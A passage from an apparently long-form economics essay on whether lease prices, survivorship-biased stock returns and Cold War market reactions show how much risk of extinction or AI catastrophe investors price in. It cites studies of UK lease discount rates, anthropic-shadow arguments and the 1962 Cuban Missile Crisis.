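Most investors expect to live for another five years, so a danger that close can affect prices without a chain of resales. Some funds could also wait for it. In 1997 Shleifer and Vishny described hedge funds that forbade withdrawals for one to three years, though such rules were uncommon because clients did not want to be stuck with a bad manager. Chow and colleagues calculate that if investors saw a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years, the thirty-year real interest rate would be 13 percentage points higher, mostly because investors would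 expect AI to bring rapid growth. A 50% chance within ten years would raise it by 6.5 points. Investors' short lives cannot explain why an effect that large is absent.

A delay does more harm, however, when the danger is close. If informed traders start to bet only two years before an event, prices still give two years of warning about a danger fifty years away, but they may give very little about one that arrives within eighteen months of the first informed trader's discovery. If the event comes before the delay ends, prices give no warning.

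The delay is harder to end when traders don't know the date of the loss. In the earlier example, they began to bet because they knew the $10 loss was near. If the loss instead has a 5% chance of happening in any year, a one-year bet gains 50 cents on average and costs a dollar to hold. The same will be true next year, so traders will stay out until they think the yearly chance is above 10% or expect other investors to become worried soon.

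Chow and colleagues accept that markets might never correct themselves if AI went from harmless to fatal overnight. They argue that anyone who refuses to bet for this reason must also doubt that traders would have noticed the danger earlier. That doubt is reasonable for extinction, because Fiona would gain nothing from extinction in year 5 or year 50, so experts like her would have no reason to correct other people's beliefs. The share price depends on what the owners believe, so if they did not believe in the danger, it would stay near $100, however sure Fiona was.

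## What 99-year and 999-year leases reveal about the far future

People who buy a flat in London often get it for only 99 or 125 years, after which it goes back to the owner of the freehold. The right to take over a flat in a century has a price today. Nobody who buys that right will live to use it, but buyers may still pay for it because they can resell it or leave it to their children. Its price is therefore a rare measure of what people will pay now for something a hundred years away.

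### Owning a home for a fixed number of years

In England and Wales, a freehold is permanent ownership and a leasehold is ownership for a fixed number of years. Most houses are freehold and nearly all flats are leasehold. New leases commonly run for 99, 125, 150, 250 or 999 years. Leaseholders pay nearly the whole price at the start and can live in the home, let it, mortgage it or sell the remaining years. According to *The time value of housing* (Bracke, Pinchbeck and Wyatt, 2018), a few private estates have owned much of central London for 300 years and used leases to keep some control over development there.

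In Singapore, leases almost always start at 99 or 999 years, and the government is by far the largest freeholder. Leaseholders can apply for extensions, but officials decide case by case. They approved about 60% of applications between 2007 and 2010.

Suppose a freehold flat costs £200,000 and an identical flat with 100 years left on its lease costs £170,000. The only difference is that the freehold continues after year 100, so buyers must value all the rents after that point at £30,000.

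### What buyers paid

Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2015) measured this gap in both places in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*. Their data covered more than 8 million home sales in England and Wales between 2004 and 2013, including almost 1.4 million flats, and about 380,000 private sales in Singapore between 1995 and 2013. For England and Wales, their main regression compares flats sold in the same month and small postcode area, and adjusts for bedrooms, bathrooms, size, age, condition, heating and parking.

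| | Years left on the lease | Price compared with a freehold |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 80–99 | 16% lower |
| | 100–124 | 10% lower |
| | 125–149 | 8% lower |
| | 150–300 | 3% lower |
| | 700 or more | No clear difference |
| Singapore | 71–85 | 24% lower |
| | 96–100 | 12% lower |
| | 800 or more | No clear difference |

Flats with shorter leases don't appear to sell for less because they are worse flats. Worse flats would also rent for less, but in about 29,000 London rental listings from 2011 and 2012, Giglio and colleagues found that rents did not vary systematically with the length of the landlord's lease. Flats with shorter leases did not take consistently longer to sell either. The lack of a price gap between the longest leases and freeholds suggests that buyers don't pay extra just for the word "freehold".

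The longest leases also provide a test for one kind of bubble, in which people pay more than the rents are worth because they expect the next buyer to do the same, forever. Only a freehold could have such a bubble, because the last owner of a lease has nobody to sell to. Coppola Comment's *How a Danish king ruined some hopeful research* (2014) quotes a companion study by the same economists, which found no significant price difference between freeholds and leases of 700 years or more in any year since 1995.

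Even at the low discount rates that the shorter leases imply, all the rents after year 700 would add about 33 pence to the price of a £200,000 flat. Buyers would ignore that amount even if they thought humanity was safe, so ignoring it doesn't show that they expect nobody to be around in 700 years.

### From lease length to a discount rate

A freehold pays rent as a share pays dividends, so the earlier formula for shares gives its price as D ÷ (r − g), where D is the yearly rent, r the discount rate and g the growth rate of rents. A lease of T years is worth that price minus today's value of a freehold that starts in T years.

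By then, rents will be e^(gT) times as high, so the freehold will be worth e^(gT) times as much. Buyers discount that by e^(−rT) because they have to wait. Multiplying the two gives

price gap, as a share of the freehold price = e^(−(r − g)T)

and solving for the rates gives

r − g = −ln(price gap) ÷ T

For leases with 100 to 124 years left, the gap is 10%. If 112 years is typical, r − g is 2.30 ÷ 112, or 2.1%. The 16% gap at about 90 years gives 2.0%, and the 8% gap at about 137 years gives 1.8%. Giglio and colleagues find that a single value of 1.9% fits reasonably well. Rents grew by at most 0.7% a year after inflation in the countries they studied, so they put the discount rate r at 2.6% or less.

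"Very Long-Run Discount Rates" (Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel, 2015) estimates that housing has returned at least 6.5% a year after inflation and costs. If buyers discounted all future rents at that rate, a 100-year lease should sell for only 0.3% less than a freehold, but the actual gap is 10% to 15%. The paper concludes that buyers discount rents in the next few decades at high rates and rents more than a century away at low ones.

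### The highest hazard rate that fits

Rents stop if humanity goes extinct, so a buyer who fears extinction should discount future rents more. The price gap on the £200,000 flat limits how much extinction risk buyers could be pricing in. If rents and prices grow by 0.7% a year, the flat will be worth about £403,000 in a century if humanity survives. Buyers pay £30,000 today for the right to own it then, which is 7.4% of that value.

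If buyers did not mind waiting or risk, they would pay so little for ownership that begins in 100 years only because they doubted anyone would be alive to collect. The price would then imply a hazard rate of 2.6% a year, which gives a 7.4% chance of surviving the century and a 93% chance of extinction (1 − e^(−0.026 × 100)). Real buyers presumably do mind waiting and risk, so fear of extinction would explain less of the low price.

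| What buyers want apart from compensation for the danger | Highest possible hazard rate | Chance of the end within a century |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.6% a year | 93% |
| 1% a year for waiting | 1.6% a year | 80% |
| 1% a year for waiting and 1% for other risks | 0.6% a year | 45% |

A ceiling of 93% rules out very little, and it depends on a guess about how fast buyers expected rents to grow. The ceiling would be 85% if they expected no growth and 98% if they expected 2% a year. The "end" here includes anything that would void the claim, such as a government confiscating property, so the ceiling for extinction alone is lower if buyers also feared those events.

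The ceiling fails if the other parts of the discount rate add up to less than zero. People who save out of worry about a depression can push the safe rate down far enough to hide a larger hazard. The risk premium on housing is unlikely to be negative, though, because houses, like shares, do badly when people most need money. In 20 countries since 1870, house prices fell by as much as 7% on average, after inflation, in the three years after a financial crisis began.

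### If the danger falls within thirty years

The hazard rate used so far is the same every year. Many people who worry about AI think the danger is concentrated in the next few decades, and the price gap is much weaker evidence about a risk of that kind.

An extinction in year 20 would wipe out the rents of both year 50 and year 150. The risk of one therefore lowers the prices of a 100-year lease and a freehold by similar proportions, and the percentage gap between them hardly changes. The next table assumes that all the danger is spread evenly over the next thirty years, with none later, and that rents grow by 0.7% a year. Every row gives the same 15% gap for a 100-year lease.

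| Chance of the end within 30 years | Return buyers want, apart from the danger | Price of a freehold, in years of rent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% | 53 |
| 50% | 2.4% | 35 |
| 90% | 1.9% | 16 |
| 99% | 1.2% | 8 |

Buyers who were nearly certain of doom within thirty years would produce the same price gap between 99-year and 999-year leases as buyers who had never thought about it, as long as the first group was a little more patient. The lease evidence therefore can't put an upper limit on the probability that buyers assign to a danger that falls entirely within those thirty years.

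The danger would appear in the last column, because it lowers home prices relative to rents. Bracke and colleagues report that a typical home in central London cost about 20 years of rent between 2006 and 2012, which is near the row for a 90% chance. Buyers who feared the next thirty years but not the centuries after that would also discount near rents heavily and distant rents lightly, the pattern Giglio and colleagues found puzzling.

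Government bond yields make that explanation very unlikely. A 90% chance of the end of the world within thirty years is a hazard rate of 7.7% a year, which should have raised yields by about that much. But UK inflation-linked bonds of up to 25 years yielded an average of only 1.4% between 1998 and 2013. Even if fear explained all of that yield, it would imply at most a 30% chance of the end within 25 years. Bond yields are therefore a far better guide than leases to dangers in the next few decades.

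### Mortgages

UK mortgage lenders typically want at least 30 years to remain on a lease when the loan ends, so a lease with fewer than about 55 to 60 years left is hard to finance. If that makes buyers pay less for shorter leases, part of the price gap between short and long leases doesn't reflect the value of distant rents, and the true discount rate is higher than the one estimated from the gap.

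Difficulty with financing should matter little for the longest leases that still show a gap. A lease with 200 years left will not become hard to finance for another 140 years. Bäcker-Peral, Hazell and Mian (2025), in *Dynamics of the Long Term Housing Yield*, find that owners of shorter leases are as likely as other owners to have a mortgage, and on similar terms.

Somebody who fears extinction can use a short lease to spend now the money that would otherwise pay for a future she doesn't expect, which a bank would not let her do. At a discount rate of 2.5% net of rent growth, a 30-year lease on the £200,000 flat should cost about £106,000. If she expects the end within thirty years, she can buy that lease and spend the other £94,000. But because of mortgage limits, she would probably need to pay for the lease in cash.

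### The right to renew

Since 1993, most owners of leasehold flats in England and Wales have had the right to add 90 years to their lease, at a price set by a tribunal if they and the freeholder can't agree. A lease with a cheap renewal attached is worth more than its remaining years, so the price gap between shorter and longer leases would understate the value of distant rents. If a freeholder made renewal slow and expensive, the gap would overstate it.

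Tribunals value the freeholder's future ownership with a fixed discount rate from a 2005 court case, which is already net of growth in property prices. *Leasehold Reform* (Ward, 2026), a report by the UK's Government Actuary's Department, gives the rate as 4.75% for houses and 5% for flats. It calculates that, at 5%, the right to own a £200,000 flat in 100 years is worth £1,521 today. The estimates of Giglio and colleagues put the same right at about £30,000.

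Bäcker-Peral and colleagues estimate that adding 90 years to a 100-year lease would raise the price of the flat by almost £25,000. At the tribunals' rate, the owner would pay the freeholder only about £1,500 for those years, plus fees and compensation for lost ground rent, the small yearly sum many leaseholders pay. This difference is hard to explain. Even so, the researchers find that almost nobody extends a lease with more than 90 years left.

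Giglio and colleagues suggest that buyers know little about the renewal process, which takes 6 to 18 months, and that a dispute can cost tens of thousands of pounds. If so, part of the gap between leases and freeholds could reflect reluctance to face the legal process. If that reluctance accounts for half of the 15% gap, the discount rate would be 3.3% instead of 2.6%, and the ceiling on the chance that the world ends within a century would rise from 93% to 96%. If buyers instead expect cheap renewals and the true gap is 25%, the ceiling falls to 88%. In both cases the ceiling is still too high to be of much use.

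The rules may soon change. The Leasehold and Freehold Reform Act 2024 provides for a review of the tribunals' discount rate, and the government asked Ward to recalculate it as a first step towards a public consultation. The 2005 rate for houses had three parts:

riskless rate (2.25%) − growth in property prices (2%) + risk premium (4.5%) = 4.75%

Ward first updates the riskless rate to 0.11% using the court's original method, and raises growth to 3% to allow for a reform of the inflation index that UK bonds follow. With the old risk premium, these give a rate of about 1.6%. He warns against using that rate alone, because its three components depend on each other. His main alternative is 6.05%. The right to own a £200,000 house in 100 years would cost about £41,000 at 1.6% and about £560 at 6.05%.

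A new rate could change lease prices even if nobody changed their mind about the next century. Anyone comparing prices before and after the reform will have to separate buyers' beliefs about the far future from their beliefs about what the tribunals will charge.

### Estimates that disagree

To avoid the effect of renewal rights, Bracke and colleagues collected sale records for central London from 1987 to 1991, when most owners of leasehold flats had no right to extend. They compared leases only with other leases, usually on the same street. The discount rate net of rent growth was 5% to 6% for very short leases and fell to about 3% for leases with nearly 100 years left. They found the same pattern in sales from 2004 to 2013, but with lower rates, at about 2% for 100 years.

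The evidence from the earlier period is weaker. When Bracke and colleagues grouped leases by length, those with 80 to 99 years left sold for only about 2% less than those with more than 900. The margin of error included both no gap and a gap of 11%. If there was no gap, buyers may have put no value on anything more than a century away, and the prices would contain no information about whether they expected anyone to be alive then.

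Cristian Badarinza and Tarun Ramadorai studied about 450 tribunal decisions on lease extensions and freehold purchases. According to Bracke and colleagues, the pair concluded that the discount rates in these decisions are high and increase with lease length, the opposite of the pattern in sale prices. Both findings can be right, because tribunals value distant rights using legal rules and expert valuations, while sale prices are what people chose to pay.

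Bäcker-Peral and colleagues have the cleanest comparison, because they observe the same flat before and after an extension. For more than 130,000 extensions since 2000, they compared the flat's price growth with that of similar flats nearby whose leases had not changed. Adding 90 years to a lease with 70 years left raises a flat's price by about 3% if the discount rate net of rent growth is 5%, and by about 16% if it is 2.7%. They estimate that this rate was around 5% until 2006 and fell to 2.7% by 2024.

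| Source | Sales | Discount rate net of rent growth | Highest chance of the end within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giglio and colleagues | England and Wales, 2004–13 | 1.9% | 93% |
| Bracke and colleagues | Central London, 1987–91 | about 3% | 98% |
| Bracke and colleagues | Central London, 2004–13 | about 2% | 93% |
| Bäcker-Peral and colleagues | England and Wales, 2000–06 | about 5% | over 99% |
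| Bäcker-Peral and colleagues | England and Wales, 2024 | 2.7% | 97% |

The last column adds rent growth of 0.7% to each rate and assumes that buyers required no return for waiting or for other risks. The estimates differ by a factor of more than two, and even the lowest allows a very high chance of doom.

Bäcker-Peral and colleagues update their estimate every month, but it would rise only slightly if buyers came to fear extinction soon, because their method deliberately cancels out most of what happens in the near future. If everybody went from seeing no danger to seeing a 50% chance of extinction within thirty years, the estimate would rise only from 2.7% to about 3.1%. Since 2006, it has fallen by more than five times that much, probably because safe interest rates fell.

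### Buyers who never think about it

Few flat buyers have an opinion about what the world will be like in 2130. When Giglio and colleagues informally asked buyers, valuers and estate agents how much a shorter lease lowers a flat's price, the answers varied widely. Compared with the data, many valuers underestimated the effect and many buyers overestimated it.

Buyers who do have a view on lease values may have taken it from a chart. After the 1993 reform, property companies began to publish charts of what they said a lease of each length was worth, and Bracke and colleagues say that valuers and tribunals came to rely on them. The charts mostly cover leases with fewer than 100 years left. If buyers follow them, the price differences between those leases reflect the chart-makers' opinions, and thousands of sales based on the same chart can't be counted as independent judgements about the future.

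Buyers who ignored the far future would pay the same for a 100-year lease as for a freehold, and the data show that most don't. But a buyer can value a longer lease for its resale price without ever considering extinction, and her discount rate would then not include that danger, however large it was. The 93% is therefore a limit on what buyers could have believed. It would also be a limit on the danger itself only if well-informed traders had corrected the buyers' mistakes, and traders cannot profit from being right about extinction.

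### Climate change and flooded land

Economists became interested in these leases largely because of climate policy, where the costs come now and most of the benefits come much later. The economist William Nordhaus has used a 4% discount rate, based on the average return on capital, in his climate model. At that rate, preventing £1 million of damage in 100 years is worth about £18,000 today. At 2.6%, it is worth about £74,000.

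Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues argue in *Climate Change and Long-Run Discount Rates* that the right rate for many climate projects is lower still. People discount distant rents at only 2.6%, even though housing is a risky investment that does badly in disasters. A project that makes disasters less harmful pays most when people are poor, so they should accept a lower return on it. This depends on climate damage being worst in futures where people are poor. Some economists think it will be worst in richer futures, because fast growth produces more emissions. If they are right, 2.6% would no longer be an upper limit.

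The same argument does not work for projects that make extinction less likely. A sea wall pays off in a bad future where people still exist, and housing prices can be used to estimate roughly how much those people would value the money. Preventing extinction changes whether there will be any people at all, and the value of that cannot be estimated from lease prices.

Buyers seem to notice distant dangers to particular places. Bäcker-Peral and colleagues find higher long-run discount rates in areas more exposed to flooding and subsidence, as we would expect if buyers doubt that a home there will still be worth having in a century. These areas may differ from the rest of the country in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Floods are also easier for a market to price than extinction or AI takeover, because buyers can look at a flood map and sellers can move somewhere else.

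## Why the record of surviving markets understates ruin

Investors often judge the danger of owning shares from a century or so of past returns. Today's share prices depend on what buyers think could still happen, including disasters that have never happened, but the record of past returns contains only what did happen, and often only in countries whose stock markets are still open. Relying on this record leads to survivorship bias, the error of judging risk only from the cases that lasted long enough to be observed.

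### A hundred markets with a 1% chance of ruin

Suppose 100 countries each have a stock market. Every year, each market has a 1% chance of a revolution that leaves its shareholders with nothing. In any other year, shares return 7%. After a century, about 37 of the markets are left (0.99^100 = 0.37).

If 100 stock markets each have a 1% chance a year of being wiped out and otherwise return 7%, about 37 will survive a century. An economist who studies only those 37 will find that shares returned 7% a year and that no shareholder ever lost everything. Across all 100 markets, the average return was 0.99 × 1.07 − 1, or 5.9% a year. Over the century, a dollar grew to $868 in the surviving markets, but to only about $318 on average across all 100.

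Shares were not necessarily underpriced. Buyers who knew about the 1% chance of ruin may have demanded a 7% return to compensate for it. Because the market survived, the economist observes the return but not the risk that buyers were compensated for.

The bias also appears when markets close because prices have fallen. *Survival* (Brown, Goetzmann and Ross, 1995) treats share prices as a random walk with a floor, and a market that touches the floor drops out of the record. For example, suppose a share price starts at $100, rises or falls by $50 each year with equal chances, and stops for good if it reaches zero. Over three years there are eight equally likely paths. Two of them hit zero, and the other six end at an average of $133. The average over all eight is still $100, so a record of only the survivors shows a gain of a third even though buyers gained nothing on average.

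The survivors' whole gain comes in the first two years, because by the third year none of them is close enough to zero to be in danger. In Brown and colleagues' model, surviving markets likewise have higher average returns near the beginning of their history than near the end. Every survivor that fell in the first year rose in the second, because those that fell again are gone. Somebody who saw only the survivors would conclude that share prices recover after a crash.

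British share prices plunged in the early 1970s, and anyone who bought at the bottom did very well. In *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History*, Goetzmann (2000) writes that we will "never know" whether the London market was certain to recover.

### How lucky was the United States?

Many estimates of long-run share returns use only US data. *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) compares share prices in 39 countries from 1921 to 1996. After inflation and without dividends, US prices rose by 4.3% a year, more than in any other country. The median for the others was 0.8%. Over 75 years, a dollar would have grown to about $23.50 at the US rate and $1.80 at the median rate.

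The median gives small countries as much weight as large ones. Goetzmann reports that an index of the non-US markets, weighted by the size of their economies, rose by 3.39% a year, less than a percentage point slower than the US market. He considers the difference too small to explain why US shares have beaten safe debt by so much.

The bias is worse for markets with short records. Many of the "emerging markets" that became popular with US investors in the 1990s were old markets that had collapsed or closed and then come back. For 11 of them, *Re-emerging Markets* (Goetzmann and Jorion, 1999) compares returns before and after the date when the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank, counted them as open to investors. They returned 1.3% a year before that date and 23.7% a year after it. Economic reforms may explain some of the difference, but the paper's simulations also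 show that the shorter a market's recorded history, the more its returns are likely to mislead.

Li and Xu (2002), in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, argue that the bias in the US record is unlikely to be large. They link the size of the bias to a market's chance of survival. In the simple case where investors in a failed market lose everything, the average wealth of investors in surviving markets equals the average across all markets divided by the chance of survival, so a large bias requires a tiny chance of survival.

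| Extra yearly return of survivors | Chance that a market lasts a century | Expected survivors out of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 37% | 14 |
| 2 points | 14% | 5 |
| 3 points | 5% | 2 |
| 6 points | 0.25% | 0.1 |

Survivorship bias could explain the whole six-point gap between returns on US shares and safe debt only if nearly every stock market had been expected to fail. Many survived, so Li and Xu call the required chance of failure unrealistic.

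*Is the United States a Lucky Survivor?* (van Binsbergen, Hua and colleagues, 2025) estimates that survivorship explains about a third of the past century's risk premium on US shares, or roughly two percentage points out of six. That looks too high compared with the table. But the estimate includes crashes that other countries suffered and the United States happened to avoid, and a market can survive a crash. It also includes a gain from investors learning that the United States was safer than they had feared. For example, if their estimate of the yearly chance of ruin fell from 2% to 1%, the share that sold for about 17 times its dividend would sell for 20 times. Shareholders would make a 20% gain that could not be repeated every year.

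Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2022), in *Stocks for the long run?*, simulated many possible thirty-year periods using returns from 39 developed countries between 1841 and 2019, including markets that other studies leave out. They estimate a 12% chance that a diversified investor would end up with less than she put in, after inflation. Estimates from US data alone put that chance much lower. Even the longer record is thin, because a century of one country's returns contains only three separate thirty-year periods.

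### Fears that did not come true

A record that includes every market can still mislead if it is too short to contain a disaster that investors were right to fear. Economists call this the peso problem. Mexico kept its currency at 12.5 pesos to the dollar from 1954 until 1976. Peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits, so in 1975 people who kept dollars seemed to be earning less for no reason. In August 1976 the government let the peso float, and it soon lost more than a third of its value.

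Suppose that savers had seen a 5% chance each year that the peso would lose 40%. Their expected loss was 2% a year, so a fair peso deposit had to pay two points more than a dollar deposit. Even if their estimate was exactly right, there was about a one in three chance of 22 years without a devaluation (0.95^22 = 0.32). An economist looking back over those years would have seen the extra interest but no devaluation, and would have wrongly concluded that the deposits were mispriced. Tsarist bonds show the reverse problem, because their buyers hoped for a rescue that never came, and so even a fair price could look too high in hindsight.

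A long enough record of currency returns will include some devaluations, and the average return will be close to what savers expected. A longer record doesn't help with extinction, because economists can only study returns in worlds that survived. Suppose investors correctly believed that there was a 1% chance of extinction each year, and bonds paid an extra percentage point because of it. Any economist alive to check would find that bondholders had earned the extra point every year and that extinction had never happened. She might reasonably conclude that they had worried too much, even though they had judged the risk correctly. Past returns therefore can't show whether a fear of extinction was justified.

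### Catastrophes that leave nobody to record them

Economists can add failed markets back into the data only if someone survives to do it, so the data could never include a human extinction. Critics of *Triumph of the Optimists*, an influential book on long-run returns, objected that it left out markets that had failed, such as Russia's, or fizzled, such as Austria's. According to CFA Institute's *What Price Risk*, the book's dataset has since grown to cover more markets. This was possible because people elsewhere survived the Russian Revolution and kept the old share prices.

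Some researchers think that our survival makes the past look safer than it was. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, uses the example of a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and that humans have a 10% chance of surviving. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, about 500 have the eruption, and people survive on 50 of them. People are also alive on the 500 planets without an eruption, so only 50 of the 550 planets where anybody can study geology have an eruption in their past. That is 9%, and the true risk was 5.5 times as high.

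The deadlier a catastrophe is, the more the surviving record understates its probability. *Anthropic shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) named this effect and concluded that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) made a similar point about cosmic disasters that destroy planets. Life on Earth has lasted nearly four billion years, but that doesn't by itself show such disasters are rare, because we could only find ourselves on a planet that had escaped them.

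Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this reasoning leaves out half of the evidence. Survivors of frequent eruptions would find few of them in their past, but frequent eruptions would probably leave no survivors, so our existence is evidence that eruptions are rare. Suppose, as in Ćirković's example, that geologists find one eruption in the last 11 periods, a rate of 9%. The next table compares two explanations, a true risk of one in two and a true risk of one in 11, assuming humans have a 10% chance of surviving any eruption.

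| | True risk of 1 in 2 | True risk of 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that humans survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| If they do, chance of the record that geologists found | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Chance of both | 0.005% | 0.35% |

The bottom row shows that the record favours the lower risk by about 72 to one. The middle row alone would wrongly suggest that it favours the higher risk by about four to one. The 10% chance of surviving an eruption doesn't affect the 72-to-one ratio, because it reduces both numbers in the bottom row by the same factor. The observed frequency is therefore a reasonable estimate, as it would be for a coin. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also defended this estimate, though it gave a high chance that its argument was missing something.

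The main question is whether we may count our own survival as evidence. Thomas compares two studies of people who eat a Mediterranean diet. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who follow the diet, their long lives are no evidence about its effects, because he would have found ten centenarians anyway. If he instead picks ten young people on the diet at random and they all reach 100, that is strong evidence for the diet. Similarly, if an economist studies the United States because it became the richest market, its survival is no evidence about its risk of ruin. If he had chosen it blindly a century ago, its survival would be evidence that the yearly chance of ruin was below about 3%, since a market with a higher chance would have had less than a 5% chance of lasting the century.

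Thomas argues that humanity's long survival is evidence that eruptions capable of wiping it out are rare, even though no humans would be left to study the record if one had happened. In a thought experiment, a Martian whose own planet is safe could have seen humanity die out. She finds humans still alive after many generations and concludes that such eruptions are rare. A human who knows the same facts has no reason to disagree with her. This seems right to me, although Thomas admits that the argument depends on a disputed question about how people should reason from the fact that they exist.

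The dispute matters less for natural disasters than it seems. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction had been one in 14,000, humans would have had about a one in a million chance of lasting that long, so they conclude that the true chance is almost certainly lower. They then allow for survivorship bias by assuming that a species must develop science before it can study its own past. In their simplest model, this changes the upper limit by less than a factor of two, however slowly science tends to develop. If extinctions were common, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually fast, and so would have short pasts.

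Humanity's survival would be no evidence about extinction risk only if science could not have developed in less than about 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, partly because some African communities were making art and advanced tools over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread.

### A century of good returns and a new danger

Neither side's argument shows that the past is a guide to the risk from AI. The limit of one in 14,000 applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they can offer no similar guarantee for dangers our ancestors did not face. US share returns since the 1920s come almost entirely from years in which no AI system could have threatened anybody. Adding the failed markets back would correct the record for wars and revolutions, but it would add no years of exposure to advanced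 AI.

The four years since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 are too short a period to provide much evidence about the risk of extinction from AI. If that risk had been 10% a year, humanity would still have had a 66% chance of surviving all four years. Survival would have been surprising, with a chance below one in 20, only if the yearly risk had exceeded about 53%. Hardly anybody thinks the risk was constant over that time, since AI systems became far more capable.

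Past returns can still help an investor plan, but how she should use them depends on which catastrophe she fears. Suppose she puts $10,000 into shares for thirty years, expects the 7% a year that surviving markets earned, and sees a 1% yearly chance of disaster. She has a 74% chance of avoiding disaster and ending up with about $76,000. If the disaster is extinction, $76,000 is the right figure for her retirement plan, because she will not be alive in the other 26% of cases. If the disaster is an AI takeover that voids human property but leaves people alive, she has a 26% chance of being old with no savings, and the record of surviving markets leaves out that outcome.

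## How stocks and bonds behaved in Cold War nuclear crises

During the Cold War, markets traded on days when many people thought a nuclear war might be about to start. Prices on those days show how investors treated a catastrophe that had never happened and that many of them did not expect to survive. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 is the best test because the danger rose suddenly, on a known evening, and had mostly passed a week later.

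### October 1962 in the markets

At 7 p.m. on Monday 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced on television that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. He said that the US Navy would stop further weapons from reaching the island and that he would not shrink from the risk of nuclear war. US shares fell 2.63% the next day, according to Finer's doctoral dissertation, *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?* (2021).

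| Date | News | US shares |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October | Rumours during the day, Kennedy's speech in the evening | Fell before the speech |
| 23 October | First trading day after the speech | Fell 2.63% |
| 24 October | Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev writes that he will not act rashly | Regained the whole loss |
| 28 October (Sunday) | Khrushchev agrees to withdraw the missiles | Closed |
| 20 November | Kennedy ends the naval blockade | About 10% higher than before the speech |

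The fall on 23 October was far from the largest of the year. Shares had lost 6.95% on 28 May, for reasons that are still unclear.

Gold and commodity prices also rose on 23 October. According to Time magazine, gold in London reached $35.175 an ounce, its highest price of 1962. That was only 0.5% above the official price of $35, but central banks were selling gold to hold the price down, so it could hardly have risen much further whatever people feared. Speculators also bid up sugar, grain, copper, rubber and cotton futures because they expected shortages, which would matter only to people who survived a war.

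Much of the selling had little to do with nuclear destruction. Shares of toy makers fell 8.8% and construction companies 6.1%, while steel companies gained 1.4% and aircraft makers 0.6%. Finer links this pattern to press reports about a war economy. Investors seem to have expected the government to buy more weapons and households to buy fewer toys, perhaps because they expected a long confrontation.

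Government debt hardly moved, with the yield on four-week Treasury bills falling by about 0.005 percentage points. If investors had come to believe there was a 1% chance that everyone would die within four weeks, the bills should have lost 1% of their value, and their annualized yield should have risen by about 13 percentage points.

Fear of a war with survivors could have hidden such a rise. Suppose an investor has an even chance of surviving, expects to consume half as much afterwards and has a γ of 2. A dollar after the war would be worth four times as much to her if she survived, so she values it today at two ordinary dollars. If the government repaid half of its debt, the war would not change what she would pay for a Treasury bill, however likely she thought war was. These effects would cancel exactly only by coincidence. A simpler explanation is that buyers of Treasury bills saw very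 little chance of war within four weeks, though trading was also light that day.

*Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2022) finds that the gap between long-term and short-term US interest rates widened sharply on a few days of the Cuban Missile Crisis and narrowed afterward. Fear of extinction in later years would widen the gap by raising long-term rates, but a rush to buy the shortest and safest government debt would also widen it by lowering short-term rates.

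### Companies in the cities most likely to be bombed

Finer looked for a pattern in share prices that fear of nuclear destruction should produce. Americans told pollsters they expected the Soviet Union to strike the largest cities first, and war games run for the National Security Council also predicted strikes on large cities. Finer used annual reports to find the headquarters of 601 companies on the New York Stock Exchange, 387 of which were based in the country's ten most populous urban areas.

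On 23 October, the shares of these big-city companies fell 0.73 percentage points more than the others, after adjusting for each company's industry and how strongly its shares usually react to the market. The gap was 0.99 points among the larger half of the companies and 0.30 points, which was not statistically significant, among the smaller half.

Human extinction would make a company in New York and one in a small town equally worthless, so fear of extinction alone should lower both share prices by the same percentage. The gap therefore suggests that some investors were thinking about a war that would destroy New York and leave the small town standing.

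The gap's later movements also fit this explanation. It narrowed on 24 October, after Khrushchev's letter, then widened until 8 November. That evening, the Defense Department published photographs showing that the missiles were leaving, and the gap narrowed sharply the next day. It had broadly closed by the end of the crisis, although a gap reappeared later in Finer's main comparison. Smaller companies in big cities lagged by more than a point by 8 November and did not catch up. Finer suggests that investors already knew where large companies were and learned about smaller ones during the crisis, but the smaller companies may have begun to lag before the speech.

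Finer ran two kinds of placebo test to see whether chance could have produced the gap:

- He shuffled the companies at random between "big city" and "elsewhere" 1,000 times. None of the shuffles gave a gap as large as 0.73 points.
- He measured the gap on each of 1,000 trading days between October 1960 and October 1964. The largest was on 23 October 1962.

These tests make pure luck unlikely, but big-city shares also tended to underperform on other days when the market fell. Finer's adjustments should remove most of that tendency, and 23 October still stands out from the usual pattern.

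The evidence from smaller areas is mixed. The six companies in Florida, close to Cuba, fell about 3.2 points more than companies in the rest of the country, and the 15 in Texas fell about 1.9 points more. Ten companies in states with important nuclear bases did no worse than others, even though the war games predicted heavy strikes there. With so few companies, neither result is reliable.

The size of the gap says little about how likely investors thought war was. If they expected a war to destroy an extra half of a big-city company's value, a gap of 0.73 points means that the chance of war rose by about 1.5 percentage points. If they expected it to destroy only an extra tenth, because the company had factories and customers all over the country, the chance rose by about 7 points. (Both figures assume that a dollar would be equally useful after the war.)

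### Canada and Mexico

The Canadian market fell 1.78% on 23 October, according to Burdekin and Siklos, and the Mexican market rose. The Canadian market had eleven larger daily falls between 1960 and 1965, and none of the crisis days is among Mexico's 20 worst days. Extinction would have made Mexican shares as worthless as American ones, but Mexican investors may have expected their country, which publicly stayed more neutral, to escape the worst damage. Prices may also have responded more slowly to news in a smaller market.

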